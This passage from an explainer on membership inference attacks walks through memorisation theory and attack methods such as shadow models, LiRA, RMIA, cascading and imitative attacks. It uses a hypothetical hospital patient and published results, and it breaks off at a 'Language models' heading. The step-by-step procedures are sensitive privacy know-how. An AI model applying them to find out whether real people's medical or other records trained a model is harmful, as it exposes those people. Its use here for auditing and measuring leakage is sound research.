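Suppose 95 out of 100 models trained with Reyes's record predict his procedure correctly, but only 30 out of 100 trained without it do. The memorisation of his record is 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65. For a patient whose stay resembled hundreds of others, both figures might be 0.95, and the memorisation would be zero. Averaged over the whole training set, memorisation equals the expected gap between a model's accuracy on its training records and on new ones. This gap is the usual measure of overfitting, and because it is an average, it can hide a few heavily memorised people.

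Feldman showed why preventing a model from memorising training data can make it less accurate. Suppose only one patient in the data has a certain unusual combination of conditions. If a few more such patients will turn up later, memorising this patient's outcome helps the model predict theirs. If the record is a one-off or contains a mistake, memorising it is useless. A single example isn't enough for the algorithm to distinguish these cases, so it has to memorise both kinds of record to benefit from the useful ones.

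This matters more when there are more rare cases. Feldman gave an example with 50,000 types of case, in which the hundredth most common type is 1/100 as common as the most common one. In a training set of 50,000 records, about 17% of the records would be the only examples of their type. An algorithm that failed to fit them would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible rate of about 15%.

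Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained 2,000 models, each on a random 70% of the training pictures, and compared the models that had a given picture with those that did not. About 32% of the pictures had a memorisation of 0.3 or more. Removing these pictures lowered accuracy on new pictures by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for removing the same number at random. They also found 1,298 test pictures for which the models' accuracy depended heavily on one training picture, usually one that looked very similar.

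But less memorisation doesn't always mean less accuracy. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave every training picture a random label and added a component to the network to predict it. Because the labels are unrelated to what the pictures show, the component can succeed only if the network's internal representation identifies individual pictures. On ImageNet, it got about 70% of the labels right. When they penalised the network for the component's success, accuracy on new pictures rose by 1.5 points, but on a smaller image collection the same penalty reduced accuracy. They suspect that memorisation helps when the training data contain too few examples of some kinds of case, which fits Feldman's argument. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) also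 says it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical data sets.

Feldman's result is about memorising the answer for a record, such as Reyes's procedure. According to *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026), Brown and colleagues later proved the stronger result that, for certain simple prediction problems, any sufficiently accurate model must contain substantial information about many of its training records, including details irrelevant to the task.

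Experiments in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) also found that, for a model of a given size, membership inference gets harder as the training data grow, until it may not be possible for an average record. Unusual records can remain exposed even when average ones are safe. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) found that their attack was more precise on records with few close neighbours than on ordinary records, except where the target had very strong protection.

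### Dropping the assumptions

The original attack requires many shadow models, the same training method as the target, similar data and a full list of confidence scores.

*ML-Leaks* showed that one shadow model can be enough. On the image model with the 78-point gap, an attack with one shadow model and one attack model did as well as the original method with ten shadow models and 100 attack models. Varying the number of shadow models from one to ten made no significant difference on the four data sets the researchers checked.

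The shadow model doesn't have to match the target exactly either. When the researchers halved or doubled several of the shadow model's settings, precision on shopping records stayed between 82% and 86%. Using a different type of model worked badly at first, so they trained three types on the same data and used their pooled outputs to train the attack model. This did about as well as knowing the target's type when the target was a neural network or a logistic regression, and somewhat worse when it was a random forest. Truex and colleagues were more optimistic about mismatched types, but they tested simpler models.

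The shadow data can even come from an unrelated subject. An attack that used a shadow model trained on internet discussion posts had a precision of 94% against the image model. This works because the attack uses only the three highest probabilities, in order of size, and ignores what they refer to. An overfitted model tends to give one very high probability and two tiny ones for a training record, whether that record is a photograph or a post. The attack doesn't always transfer this well. Against a Google model trained on shopping records, precision was 90% with similar shadow data and 80% with data on people's locations.

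The simplest attack in *ML-Leaks* uses no shadow models. The investigator sends the target random records, notes the highest probability in each answer, and sets a cut-off that only the top 10% of these exceed. He then flags a real record as training data if the target's highest probability for it is above the cut-off. This attack was only slightly worse than the others on many data sets, but it failed on some, including one for a model that sorted shoppers into 10 styles.

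Choquette-Choo and colleagues removed the need for confidence scores. The crudest way to do this is to flag a record as a member whenever the target gets it right. If a model is right about 99.9% of its training records and 65.9% of others, as Google's shopping model was, the attacker is correct for 99.9% of members and for the 34.1% of non-members that the model gets wrong. With equal numbers of each, the attacker's accuracy is:

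1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2 = 1/2 + (0.999 − 0.659)/2 = 67%

A more accurate attack tests how stable the model's answer is when the record changes. The investigator could repeatedly change a few random details in Reyes's record and ask for a prediction each time. If the model still answers "gallbladder removal" for 95% of the altered records, Reyes's record is far from the border with any other answer, which suggests that the model trained on it. The investigator sets the cut-off by running the same test on a shadow model. In a logistic regression, a record's distance from the border gives exactly the same information as its confidence score. Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected something similar in more complex models, and their results support this. The table shows the accuracy of each attack on neural networks.

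| Target's training data | Flag every correct answer | Confidence scores | Labels for altered records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas hospital stays | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% |
| Shopping, 100 styles | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% |
| Places visited | 72.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% |
| Census records, income | 58.7% | 59.9% | 58.7% |

These attacks used 10,000 queries, which would cost about a dollar at the researchers' assumed price. For images, about 2,500 queries were enough to match the attack that used scores. However, according to *OSLO* (2024), such attacks have trouble identifying many members when the attacker can accept only a few false positives.

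Most of the targets in these studies were badly overfitted, which makes the simplified attacks look more effective than they would be against better models. The image model that *ML-Leaks* attacked successfully classified only 22% of new pictures correctly, so it would be useless in practice. Choquette-Choo and colleagues said they aimed to show that labels are sufficient where earlier attacks had already worked, and they left larger training sets to future research. On a target that overfits less, an investigator may need to return to training many shadow models, some with a particular record and some without it, and compare their scores for that record.

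### Testing a table of invented people

Some organisations release synthetic data instead of a model. A hospital, for example, might train a generator on its patients' records and publish the invented patients it produces. Companies and health agencies are interested in synthetic data as a way to share information without exposing anyone. An investigator then has only the published table to study, without any predictions or confidence scores.

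German, Samira and colleagues (2025), in *MIA-EPT*, adapted shadow training to this situation. They reasoned that if a generator has memorised Reyes's record, some of the invented patients will resemble him, and a model trained on those patients will be unusually good at guessing his details. The attack has five steps:

1. Train shadow generators on known records, and have each produce a synthetic table.
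2. For each table, train a small model per column that predicts that column from the others, such as age from diagnosis, sex and length of stay.
3. Take real records that the shadow generator did and did not train on, hide one detail at a time, and note how well the small models guess it.
4. Train an attack classifier to tell members from non-members by these errors.
5. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the hospital's published table and Reyes's real record, and give the errors to the classifier.

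If the small models predict that Reyes is 53 when he is 54, but predict his diagnosis correctly, both results become part of his error profile. The profile can also include his actual details, since a generator may memorise some values more easily than others.

German and colleagues tested the attack on diffusion models, generators that learn to turn random noise into realistic records in small steps. The data came from MIDST, a 2025 competition to identify the training records behind synthetic tables. The organisers trained each generator on 20,000 transactions from a Czech bank and gave competitors 30 shadow models for each type (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026, *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025*). German and colleagues used 25 of these for training and the other five for testing.

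When set to wrongly flag 10% of non-members, the attack correctly flagged 15% to 22% of members, depending on the generator. Random guessing would flag 10% of members. Given one member and one non-member, the attack rated the member as more likely to have been in the training data 54% to 60% of the time. In the competition, it flagged 20% of members and came second, behind an attack that flagged 23%, in the category for generators that produce several linked tables. An investigator who tested 100 members and 100 non-members would flag about 20 of the members and 10 of the non-members. This shows that the synthetic tables leaked something, but a flag would be weak evidence that the hospital had used any one patient's record.

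An attacker outside the competition would probably do worse. German and colleagues' method relies on shadow generators trained on real records of the same kind as the target's, although they conclude that their attack works without additional real data. They also assume that the attacker knows the generator's design. The competition supplied both the records and the design, but a hospital that publishes a synthetic table might reveal neither.

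Access to the generator makes a larger difference. Shafieinejad and colleagues report that the winning team in the single-table category flagged 25% of members using only the synthetic data and 46% when it also had the generator's parameters. The choice of generator also matters. German and colleagues identified the fewest members when the generator was TabSyn, which works on a compressed version of each record, and *FERMI* (2026) also reports that TabSyn was much less vulnerable than two generators that work on the records directly. Shafieinejad and colleagues left open whether such designs are safer or whether researchers have just spent less time attacking them.

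## Testing membership one record at a time

The attack model in the hospital example gave the same 80% chance of membership to every gallbladder patient whose correct procedure got a probability above 0.9. But almost any competent model would be confident about a textbook case, whether or not it had trained on that patient's record. For a patient with a strange mix of diagnoses, a model might be confident only if it had seen the record. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test that accounts for this difference, the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA). An investigator trains many shadow models, some with a particular record and some without, and checks which group the target resembles on that record.

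### The membership game

Researchers define membership inference as a game between a challenger, who trains the model, and an attacker:

1. The challenger draws a training set at random from a population of records and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger tosses a fair coin. On heads he picks a record from the training set, and on tails he draws a new one from the population.
3. He gives the attacker the record, including its correct answer.
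4. The attacker queries the model and can draw other records from the same population, for example to train shadow models. She then says "member" or "non-member".
5. She wins if she is right.

An attacker who guesses at random wins half the time. She gets the full record and similar data, but not the model's parameters or the list of training records. In experiments, researchers usually train one model and test the attack on thousands of records, half of which were in its training data.

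### Why average accuracy misleads

The obvious way to score a membership attack is to count how often it guesses correctly. Carlini and colleagues did this for a very simple attack on a network they had trained on 25,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in 10 categories. The network classified 92% of new pictures correctly. The attack guessed that a picture was in the training data if the network's loss on it, a measure of its error, was below a cut-off. It was right 60% of the time.

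They then looked at the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which the attack rated most likely to be members. Only 48% of them were. The attack was right about every picture in the 1% with the highest loss, which it marked as non-members. So it could rule pictures out but couldn't reliably identify any member, because a model rarely does badly on a picture it has trained on but does well on many easy pictures it has never seen.

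Average accuracy also doesn't show how the risk is spread across patients. Suppose attack A identifies one patient in 1,000 with certainty and guesses about the rest, while attack B has a 50.05% chance of being right about each patient. Both are 50.05% accurate. Attack B is useless, but attack A exposes 10 people in a hospital with 10,000 patients.

Carlini and colleagues therefore recommended reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. The researcher sets the cut-off so strictly that the attack wrongly flags only, say, 0.1% of non-members, then measures the share of members it flags. With 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members, a false-positive rate of 0.1% allows 25 wrong flags. If the attack flags 2,100 members at that cut-off, its true-positive rate is 8.4%. Guessing would flag about 25 members. The loss attack flagged none, and was no better than guessing at any false-positive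 rate below 20%.

They preferred this measure to precision because precision changes with the share of tested records that are members, which an outsider often doesn't know.

### Two curves for one record

The ideal test would compare how likely training is to produce the target model with the record and without it. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test can flag more members at the same false-positive rate. Nobody can calculate those likelihoods for a whole neural network, so LiRA instead uses a single number, the model's confidence in the correct answer for that record.

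To test Daniel Reyes's record, the investigator follows these steps:

1. Train many shadow models on random samples of similar records, half of them with Reyes's record included.
2. Ask each shadow model for p, the probability of the procedure Reyes actually had, and convert it to a score, log(p / (1 − p)).
3. Calculate the mean and variance of the scores from the "in" models, and draw a normal curve with that mean and variance. Do the same for the "out" models.
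4. Send Reyes's record to the hospital's model and convert its answer to a score in the same way.
5. Divide the height of the "in" curve at that score by the height of the "out" curve. Flag Reyes as a member if the ratio is above a chosen cut-off.

The conversion matters because raw probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, where a normal curve fits them badly. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 are almost the same, but they convert to scores of 4.6 and 9.2. When Carlini and colleagues added the conversion to an older attack that used only "out" models, its true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% rose from 1.3% to 4.7%.

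Suppose the "in" models' scores for Reyes have a mean of 5 and the "out" models' scores a mean of 2, both with a variance of 1. If the hospital's model gives his procedure a probability of 0.982, its score is 4, and the ratio is:

e^(−(4 − 5)²/2) / e^(−(4 − 2)²/2) = e^1.5 ≈ 4.5

A score of 4 is about 4.5 times as likely from a model that trained on his record as from one that didn't. If the hospital's model returns 0.93 instead, as in the earlier example, the score is 2.6 and the ratio is about 0.065, so that score is about 15 times as likely from a model that didn't train on his record. The attack model for all gallbladder patients classified the same answer as a sign of membership.

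For the textbook patient, the "in" and "out" curves have means of 2.02 and 2. A score of 4 gives a ratio of 1.04, so the investigator learns almost nothing about membership from it, however confident the model is.

Even a ratio of 4.5 is fairly weak evidence. On Reyes's curves, about 2.3% of models not trained on his record would score 4 or more. To reduce that to 0.1%, the investigator would have to require a score of at least 5.09, which 46% of models trained on the record would reach.

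The curves let the investigator estimate such small probabilities from relatively few models. If he just counted how many of 256 "out" models scored as high as the target, he couldn't set a false-positive rate below 1 in 256, or about 0.4%. But he has to trust the shape of the curve far out in its tail, where he has few or no scores to check it against.

He also doesn't need a new batch of models for every patient, as long as he knows in advance which patients he will be asked about. If he trains each of 256 models on a random half of the records, each record will be in the training data of about 128 models and absent from the rest.

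### When the record arrives too late

If a new patient comes forward after the investigator has finished training, none of his shadow models include that patient's record. Carlini and colleagues proposed a cheaper version of LiRA for this situation, which uses only the "out" curve. The investigator calculates how unusual the target's score would be for a non-member:

Λ = 1 − P(an "out" model scores higher than the target)

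For Reyes's score of 4, this gives 1 − 0.023 = 0.977. The textbook patient has the same "out" curve, so a score of 4 also gives 0.977 for that patient, even though it provides almost no evidence of membership in that case. The version with both curves can distinguish the two patients.

Carlini and colleagues reported that using only "out" models caused a small loss of power. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this version flagged 7.1% of the CIFAR-10 members, compared with 8.4% for the full version. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, ran the published code and found the "out"-only version far weaker than reported, and they cite two other teams who found the same. In their tests on CIFAR-10, it flagged 1.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, compared with 3.4% for the full version.

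### What LiRA found

Carlini and colleagues compared LiRA with eight earlier attacks, using 256 shadow models and targets trained with the usual precautions against overfitting. The table shows some results on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 categories) and on a small language model trained on sentences from WikiText-103. The middle rows show the original shadow-model attack and a 2019 attack by Sablayrolles and colleagues, which sets a separate cut-off for each record.

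| Attack | Members flagged, CIFAR-10 | Members flagged, CIFAR-100 | Members flagged, WikiText | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss cut-off | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 59.4% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 0.3% | 1.6% | not tested | 59.6% |
| Sablayrolles and colleagues | 1.7% | 7.4% | 1.0% | 56.3% |
| LiRA | 8.4% | 27.6% | 1.4% | 63.8% |

The shares of members flagged are measured at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The 2019 attack has lower accuracy than a simple loss cut-off, but it finds many members that the cut-off misses.

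Carlini and colleagues describe LiRA as ten times more powerful than earlier attacks at low false-positive rates, but the gain varies widely. On CIFAR-10, LiRA flagged about four times as many members as the best earlier attack at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and about 20 times as many at 0.001%. On the language model, it flagged 1.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 1.1% for the best earlier attack.

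Part of the gain comes from querying the target on altered copies of a picture. Developers often train image models on mirrored and slightly shifted copies, so a model may be unusually confident about those too. LiRA flagged 5.6% of the CIFAR-10 members with one query per picture and 8.4% with 18 altered copies per picture.

Models that overfitted more were generally easier to attack, but some models with the same gap between training and test accuracy differed a hundredfold in how many members LiRA could flag. When Carlini and colleagues compared many CIFAR-10 models, the more accurate ones tended to be more vulnerable. A hospital therefore can't conclude from a small gap that its most unusual patients are safe from the attack.

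Unusual records were much easier to identify, as Feldman's work on memorisation would suggest. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 deliberately mislabelled pictures to the training data of a group of models. The "in" and "out" curves nearly overlapped for ordinary pictures but were much further apart for the mislabelled ones.

An attacker doesn't have to match the target's training exactly. LiRA worked just as well when the shadow models and the target shared no training records, though it flagged fewer members when the attacker's pictures came from a different source. In one test, using a network design similar to the target's, but not identical, reduced the share of members flagged from 5% to 4%. Knowing how the developer had altered the training pictures mattered more.

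The attack's success also depends on what the target returns. *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically what happens when a service returns the full list of probabilities, only the probability of the correct answer, or only the answers whose probabilities are above a threshold. The attacker generally does worse with less information. She also does worse when outcomes are hard to predict, because a model whose confidence matches its real success rate will then be less confident about members and non-members alike.

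LiRA's biggest practical problem is the time it takes to train the shadow models. A CIFAR-10 model took Carlini and colleagues about six minutes to train, so 256 of them take about a day on the same machine. If the target took a week to train, 256 shadow models would take almost five years. With fewer than about 64 models, LiRA gets much weaker because there are too few scores to estimate the curves. Assuming that every record's curve has the same variance and estimating only the means separately helps, but doesn't fully make up for the missing models.

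### Comparing a patient with other patients

Zarifzadeh and colleagues designed an attack called RMIA that can work with a single shadow model. It makes up for having fewer models by using ordinary records, which require no extra training.

Suppose the hospital's model gives Reyes's procedure a probability of 0.93, and the shadow models trained without his record give it 0.60 on average, a ratio of 1.55. The ratio could be high because the hospital's model trained on his record, or because it is more confident than the shadow models about everybody. To find out, the investigator calculates the same ratio for thousands of other patients. If the hospital's model gives another patient's procedure 0.95 and the shadow models give it 0.94, that patient's ratio is 1.01. Reyes's membership score is the share of the other patients whose ratios are lower than his.

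Comparing each person's record with other records makes the false-positive rate easy to control. In the simplest setting, an investigator who flags only people whose records beat 99.9% of the others should wrongly flag about 0.1% of non-members. In the CIFAR-10 tests, around 2,500 other records were enough, which is 10% of the number used to train the target model.

With one shadow model on CIFAR-10, RMIA flagged 1.2% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, while the version of LiRA with only an "out" curve flagged 0.5%. When comparing a member with a non-member, RMIA ranked the member higher 69% of the time, and LiRA did so 53% of the time. With 127 shadow models, RMIA's ranking accuracy rose only to 72%, but the share of members it flagged at the 0.01% rate rose to 4.2%. One or two shadow models are therefore enough to estimate a model's average leakage, but an investigator who wants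 to identify particular people with confidence still benefits from many.

Large targets are harder to attack. Against a model trained on ImageNet, which has about 20 times as many pictures, RMIA with one shadow model flagged 0.06% of members at the same false-positive rate. LiRA with only an "out" curve flagged 0.01%, and an earlier attack that uses no shadow models did as well as RMIA.

### Using known members to find others

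LiRA tests each record independently, but Du, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks*, a paper for the 2026 NDSS security conference, that whether one record was used in training can be evidence about others. Suppose two patients had very similar and unusual stays, and the hospital's model is surprisingly confident about both. Training on either record could explain this. If the investigator establishes that the hospital used one of them, the case for the other gets weaker.

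Their cascading attack, CMIA, uses these connections in rounds. The investigator first runs LiRA on every record and picks out those that are almost certainly members or non-members. To decide what counts as almost certain, he runs the attack on one of his own shadow models, whose members he knows. He accepts a record as a member only if it scores higher than every non-member did in that trial run. He then trains new shadow models that all include the near-certain members and leave out the near-certain non-members, and tests every record again. After up to 10 rounds, he combines all the shadow models for a final test.

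On CIFAR-10, the cascade increased the share of members flagged at a false-positive rate of 0.1% from 8.5% with LiRA alone to 9.7%. The relative gain was larger on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that is hard to attack. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, LiRA flagged 0.12% of members and the cascade flagged 0.77%.

The cascade makes attacks stronger but takes longer to run. For CIFAR-10 it took 34.8 hours on eight graphics processors, while plain LiRA took 5.8. When Du and colleagues trained only 64 models per round, the cascade did better than LiRA in the same amount of time. However, the method needs many records to test together. When they tested the MNIST records in batches of 100 instead of all 60,000 together, the share flagged fell from 0.77% to 0.27%. With records tested one at a time, the cascade was no better than LiRA, so Reyes would gain nothing from it if he were the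 only patient asking.

### Borrowing the "in" curve

The same paper's proxy attack, PMIA, suits an investigator who has to answer questions from patients he didn't know about in advance. He trains 256 shadow models once, on his own records. When Reyes arrives, the investigator builds the "out" curve from those models' scores on Reyes's record, as in the version of LiRA that takes less computing. For the "in" curve, he finds patients like Reyes in his own data, such as those who had the same procedure or the 10 with the most similar records, and collects their scores from the shadow models that trained on them. He can then calculate a ratio without training on Reyes's record.

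In the tests on CIFAR-10, the proxy attack flagged 3.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 2.6% for RMIA and 0.8% for the version of LiRA with only an "out" curve. Preparing for the attack takes as much computation as preparing for LiRA, but each later question takes little, and answering all the questions in the MNIST test took 16 seconds. The attack needs good proxies, and its power dropped noticeably when the attacker's pictures came from a different source than the target's, since the curves borrowed from the proxies no longer fitted.

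### Many shadow models in one network

Bai and colleagues tried to reduce the computation needed to train shadow models with a method they call SHAPOOL. Shadow models usually have nearly the same design, yet each one learns the basics of the task from scratch. Training a few and making extra versions by randomly deleting some of their parameters added little, because the altered versions behaved too much like the originals. Useful shadow models have to behave like the target, differ from each other and train on different samples of the data.

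SHAPOOL meets these conditions with a single large network made of interchangeable parts. In most tests, the network had four layers with four alternative blocks in each, and a record passed through one block per layer. This gives 256 possible paths (4 × 4 × 4 × 4), each of which can serve as a shadow model. Before training, the researchers assign each record to randomly chosen paths, so they know which records each path was trained on. Paths that share blocks tend to give similar answers, so the training procedure penalises similarity. Because each path has been trained on far fewer records than an ordinary shadow model, the researchers then train the selected paths a little further on about a tenth of the data.

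For full LiRA on CIFAR-10, four such networks took 4.0 hours to train, compared with 33.7 hours for 128 separate shadow models of the same type. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack flagged 14% of members, against 16% with separate models. Across the data sets and network designs tested with large numbers of shadow models, training time for LiRA fell by between 82% and 91%. For full RMIA on CIFAR-100, training time fell from 16 hours to 4, and the share of members flagged at a false-positive rate of 0.1% went from 40% to 39%.

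The saving depends on redesigning the shadow model with interchangeable blocks, which can make it less like the target. The larger network also needs more data, so SHAPOOL may work less well for investigators with few records of their own.

### A shadow model that copies the target

Ordinary shadow models vary for reasons unrelated to the target. One may be confident about gallbladder patients while another isn't, so the "in" and "out" curves are wide and overlap. Du, Chen and colleagues reduce this variation in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, by training the shadow models to behave like the particular target. They explain in a longer version of the paper (2025) that knowing the target's answers reduces the variance of the scores on average, so an investigator needs fewer models to estimate where the two groups' scores lie.

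The method, IMIA, combines a surrogate with a shadow model by using both the target's answers and real outcomes to train a pair of models:

1. The investigator starts training a model on his own records and their real outcomes, as he would for a shadow model, and saves a copy partway through.
2. He continues training the model to match the target's probabilities on those records, as he would for a surrogate. The result is an imitative "out" model.
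3. He picks the records in his own data that the target handles best, 100 for each possible answer, and trains the saved copy on their real outcomes. The result is an imitative "in" model, which has deliberately memorised records known to him.

The investigator repeats this with different samples of his data to get 10 pairs. The matching step gives extra weight to the correct answer and the most likely wrong one, because he uses the gap between them as the membership score. With 100 possible answers, each of those two gets 11 times the weight of any other.

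The imitative "out" model serves as a prediction of how the target would treat Reyes if it had never seen his record. If the hospital's model is much more confident about him than the copies are, the copies have probably missed something that the hospital's model learned from his record. The "in" models then show how much extra confidence training on a record typically adds, using patients who had the same procedure. With s for the target's score, the final comparison is:

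Λ = (s − average "out" score)² − (s − average "in" score)²

For a score of 4 and averages of 2 and 5, this gives 4 − 1 = 3. A positive result means the target's score is closer to the "in" average. The calculation is equivalent to LiRA's ratio if both curves have the same fixed variance, so the investigator only has to estimate the averages.

Du and colleagues ran the competing attacks on CIFAR-10 with one graphics processor. The table shows the share of members each attack flagged at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

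| Attack | Trains on the tested records | Hours | Members flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA, "out" curve only | No | 142 | 0.9% |
| RMIA | No | 80 | 0.8% |
| Proxy attack | No | 143 | 1.8% |
| Imitative attack | No | 6.7 | 3.4% |
| LiRA, both curves | Yes | 142 | 2.6% |
| RMIA | Yes | 80 | 0.6% |
| Imitative attack | Yes | 7.0 | 3.6% |

The imitative attack took about 5% of the time that LiRA and the proxy attack did and flagged more members. Part of that lead may come from the comparison itself, since Du and colleagues ran the other attacks with default settings, which they acknowledge may not be the best for every data set. RMIA does worse than LiRA in this table, but Zarifzadeh and colleagues found it at least as good on CIFAR-10. Full LiRA flagged 2.6% of members here and over 8% in two of the other studies, so percentages from different papers can't be ranked together.

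A test in the longer version is more informative because it changes only how the models learn. The attack flagged 1.5% of the CIFAR-10 members with ordinary shadow training, 2.5% with standard distillation and 3.4% with imitative training. Copying the target therefore helped by itself, and the special weighting and objective used in imitative training added a similar gain.

The longer version also includes the Texas hospital stays. When the attacker didn't train on the tested patients' records, the imitative attack flagged 10.6% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 5.7% for the proxy attack and 0.2% for LiRA. When the attacker could train on those records, the imitative attack flagged 24.9% and LiRA 24.2%. Imitation is most useful to an investigator who can't train on the records being tested or can't train hundreds of models.

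Imitative training saves computing time but needs more queries. With LiRA, an investigator can query the hospital's model once about Reyes and use shadow models trained without it. With imitative training, he has to send the model all of his own records first, which may be expensive or conspicuous on a paid service, and train new copies for each target model. The attack also works better when the target returns probabilities. When Du and colleagues trained the copies on the target's labels instead, the share of CIFAR-10 members flagged fell from 3.4% to 2.0%, and even then the final test used the target's confidence.

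## How reliable a membership verdict is

If LiRA flags Daniel Reyes's record, the probability that the hospital trained its model on that record depends on the attack's true-positive and false-positive rates and on the base rate. The base rate is the share of members among the people the investigator might test.

### From a flag to a probability

Suppose an attack flags 5% of members and 0.1% of non-members, and an investigator runs it on 100,000 people. If half of them are members, it flags 2,500 members and 50 non-members, so 98% of the flagged people are members. If only 1,000 are members, it flags 50 members and 99 non-members, and the precision falls to 34%. With TPR and FPR for the true-positive and false-positive rates and π for the base rate, the formula is:

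precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The calculation is easier in odds. A flag from this attack multiplies the odds of membership by TPR / FPR, which is 50, so odds of 1 to 1 become 50 to 1, and odds of 1 to 99 become 50 to 99. LiRA's ratio for a single record also multiplies the odds. Reyes's ratio was 4.5, so he has an 82% chance of being a member if the odds were even beforehand, and a 33% chance if only one patient in ten was a member.

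Even odds might be reasonable for Reyes, since the hospital treated him and could easily have used his record. Someone who tests names from a phone book against a model trained on cancer patients should start with much lower odds. Either way, the base rate is a judgement, and the hospital's lawyers could dispute it.

An insurer looking for cancer patients might find a list useful if 34% of the names on it are correct, because random picks would be correct 1% of the time. A court that relied on the same list would be wrong about roughly two-thirds of the people on it. An auditor measuring only how much a model leaks can report the true-positive and false-positive rates without knowing the base rate.

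This attack misses 95% of members, so the absence of a flag is very weak evidence that someone is not a member. Someone with even odds of membership before the attack still has a 49% chance of being a member if it doesn't flag them.

### LiRA against better-trained models

Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, argue that earlier tests overstated how well LiRA works. Those tests often attacked models that were far too confident about their training records, set the cut-off for membership with data an outsider wouldn't have, and assumed that half of the candidates were members. Jebreel and colleagues removed these advantages but still gave the attacker 256 shadow models and data from the same source as the target's. They tested the attack on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs, 51,839 pictures of traffic signs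 and 197,324 shopping records.

They first changed only how the models were trained. Some models followed the settings of the original LiRA study. Others had stronger measures against overfitting, such as more varied alterations to the training pictures and randomly switching off some neurons. For pictures, they also combined these measures with a network pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows the share of members that LiRA flagged at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

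| Data | Original settings | Stronger measures | Stronger measures and pre-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.3% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.8% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Traffic signs | 0.3% | not tested | 0.1% |
| Shopping records | 4.5% | 0.8% | not tested |

The stronger measures lowered accuracy on new records by less than two percentage points. The pre-trained networks were the most accurate, classifying 84% of new pictures correctly on CIFAR-100, compared with 69% under the original settings.

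The improvement came mainly from reducing overconfidence. The original CIFAR-10 models correctly classified 99.9% of their training pictures and 93.6% of new ones, but their average loss was 71 times as high on the new pictures. The stronger measures cut that ratio to 1.9. Across 41 ways of training a model, a higher ratio generally went with more members being flagged. A hospital could therefore use the ratio as a warning sign without running an attack.

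An attacker who knows which records the target trained on can place the cut-off just above the highest-scoring non-member. Jebreel and colleagues aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001%, which allows no false positives among 25,000 non-members, so this cut-off gives 100% precision by construction. A real outsider has to estimate the cut-off from shadow models. To imitate this, the researchers treated each of the 256 models as the target in turn and used the median cut-off from the other 255. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10.

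| How the target learned | Members flagged | Precision if 50% are members | Precision if 10% are members | Precision if 1% are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 4.0% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Stronger measures | 0.2% | 98.4% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| Stronger measures and pre-trained network | 0.1% | 91.5% | 70.8% | 49.1% |

With the stronger measures, the actual false-positive rate averaged 0.033%, 33 times the intended rate. It varied so much that one or a few of the 256 targets probably account for most of that average. The cut-off worked roughly as planned on most targets, but an attacker cannot know whether his target is one of the exceptions. He can reduce the problem by assuming that every record's scores have the same variance. Under the stronger measures, that version of LiRA had a precision of 96.7% if one candidate in ten was a member and 80.1% if one in a hundred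 was.

### Different runs flag different records

Jebreel and colleagues also repeated the whole CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times with the same settings but different random choices. They counted a picture as exposed in a run if LiRA correctly flagged it in at least one of the 128 models trained on it. For any two runs, about half of the pictures exposed in either were exposed in both. Only 367 of the 4,833 pictures exposed in at least one run, or 7.6%, were exposed in all 12. When the researchers also varied the training settings and the network design, the overlap fell as low as 2.5%.

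Agreement among 12 runs is a strict standard, because one miss excludes a picture. The two-run figure better indicates what a second laboratory would find. But requiring stronger evidence within each run didn't help. About 400 pictures passed a test that required correct flags in at least 64 models and no false flags, and none passed it in every run.

LiRA's ranking of the pictures from most to least exposed was steadier. On average, two runs shared 330 of their 500 most exposed pictures. Pictures that dropped off a list usually ranked just below it, and about 90% of them were still among the most exposed 6%. Jebreel and colleagues conclude that LiRA is better at ranking records by risk than at picking out a small, definite set of exposed ones. A hospital that wants to protect its most exposed patients should therefore include more patients than a single run ranks as most exposed.

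The original, more generous tests are still useful. A developer testing its own model before release knows which records it used, so it can fairly use them to set the cut-off. It also has reason to assume a strong attacker, since it can't know who will try. Jebreel and colleagues themselves recommend LiRA for estimating the most a model could leak, and note that disagreement between retrained models doesn't protect the people whose records trained the one model a company releases. Overfitting can also return when data are scarce or lopsided, as they might be for a rare disease.

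Their own tests covered only fairly small models that sort pictures or shoppers into categories.

### Language models

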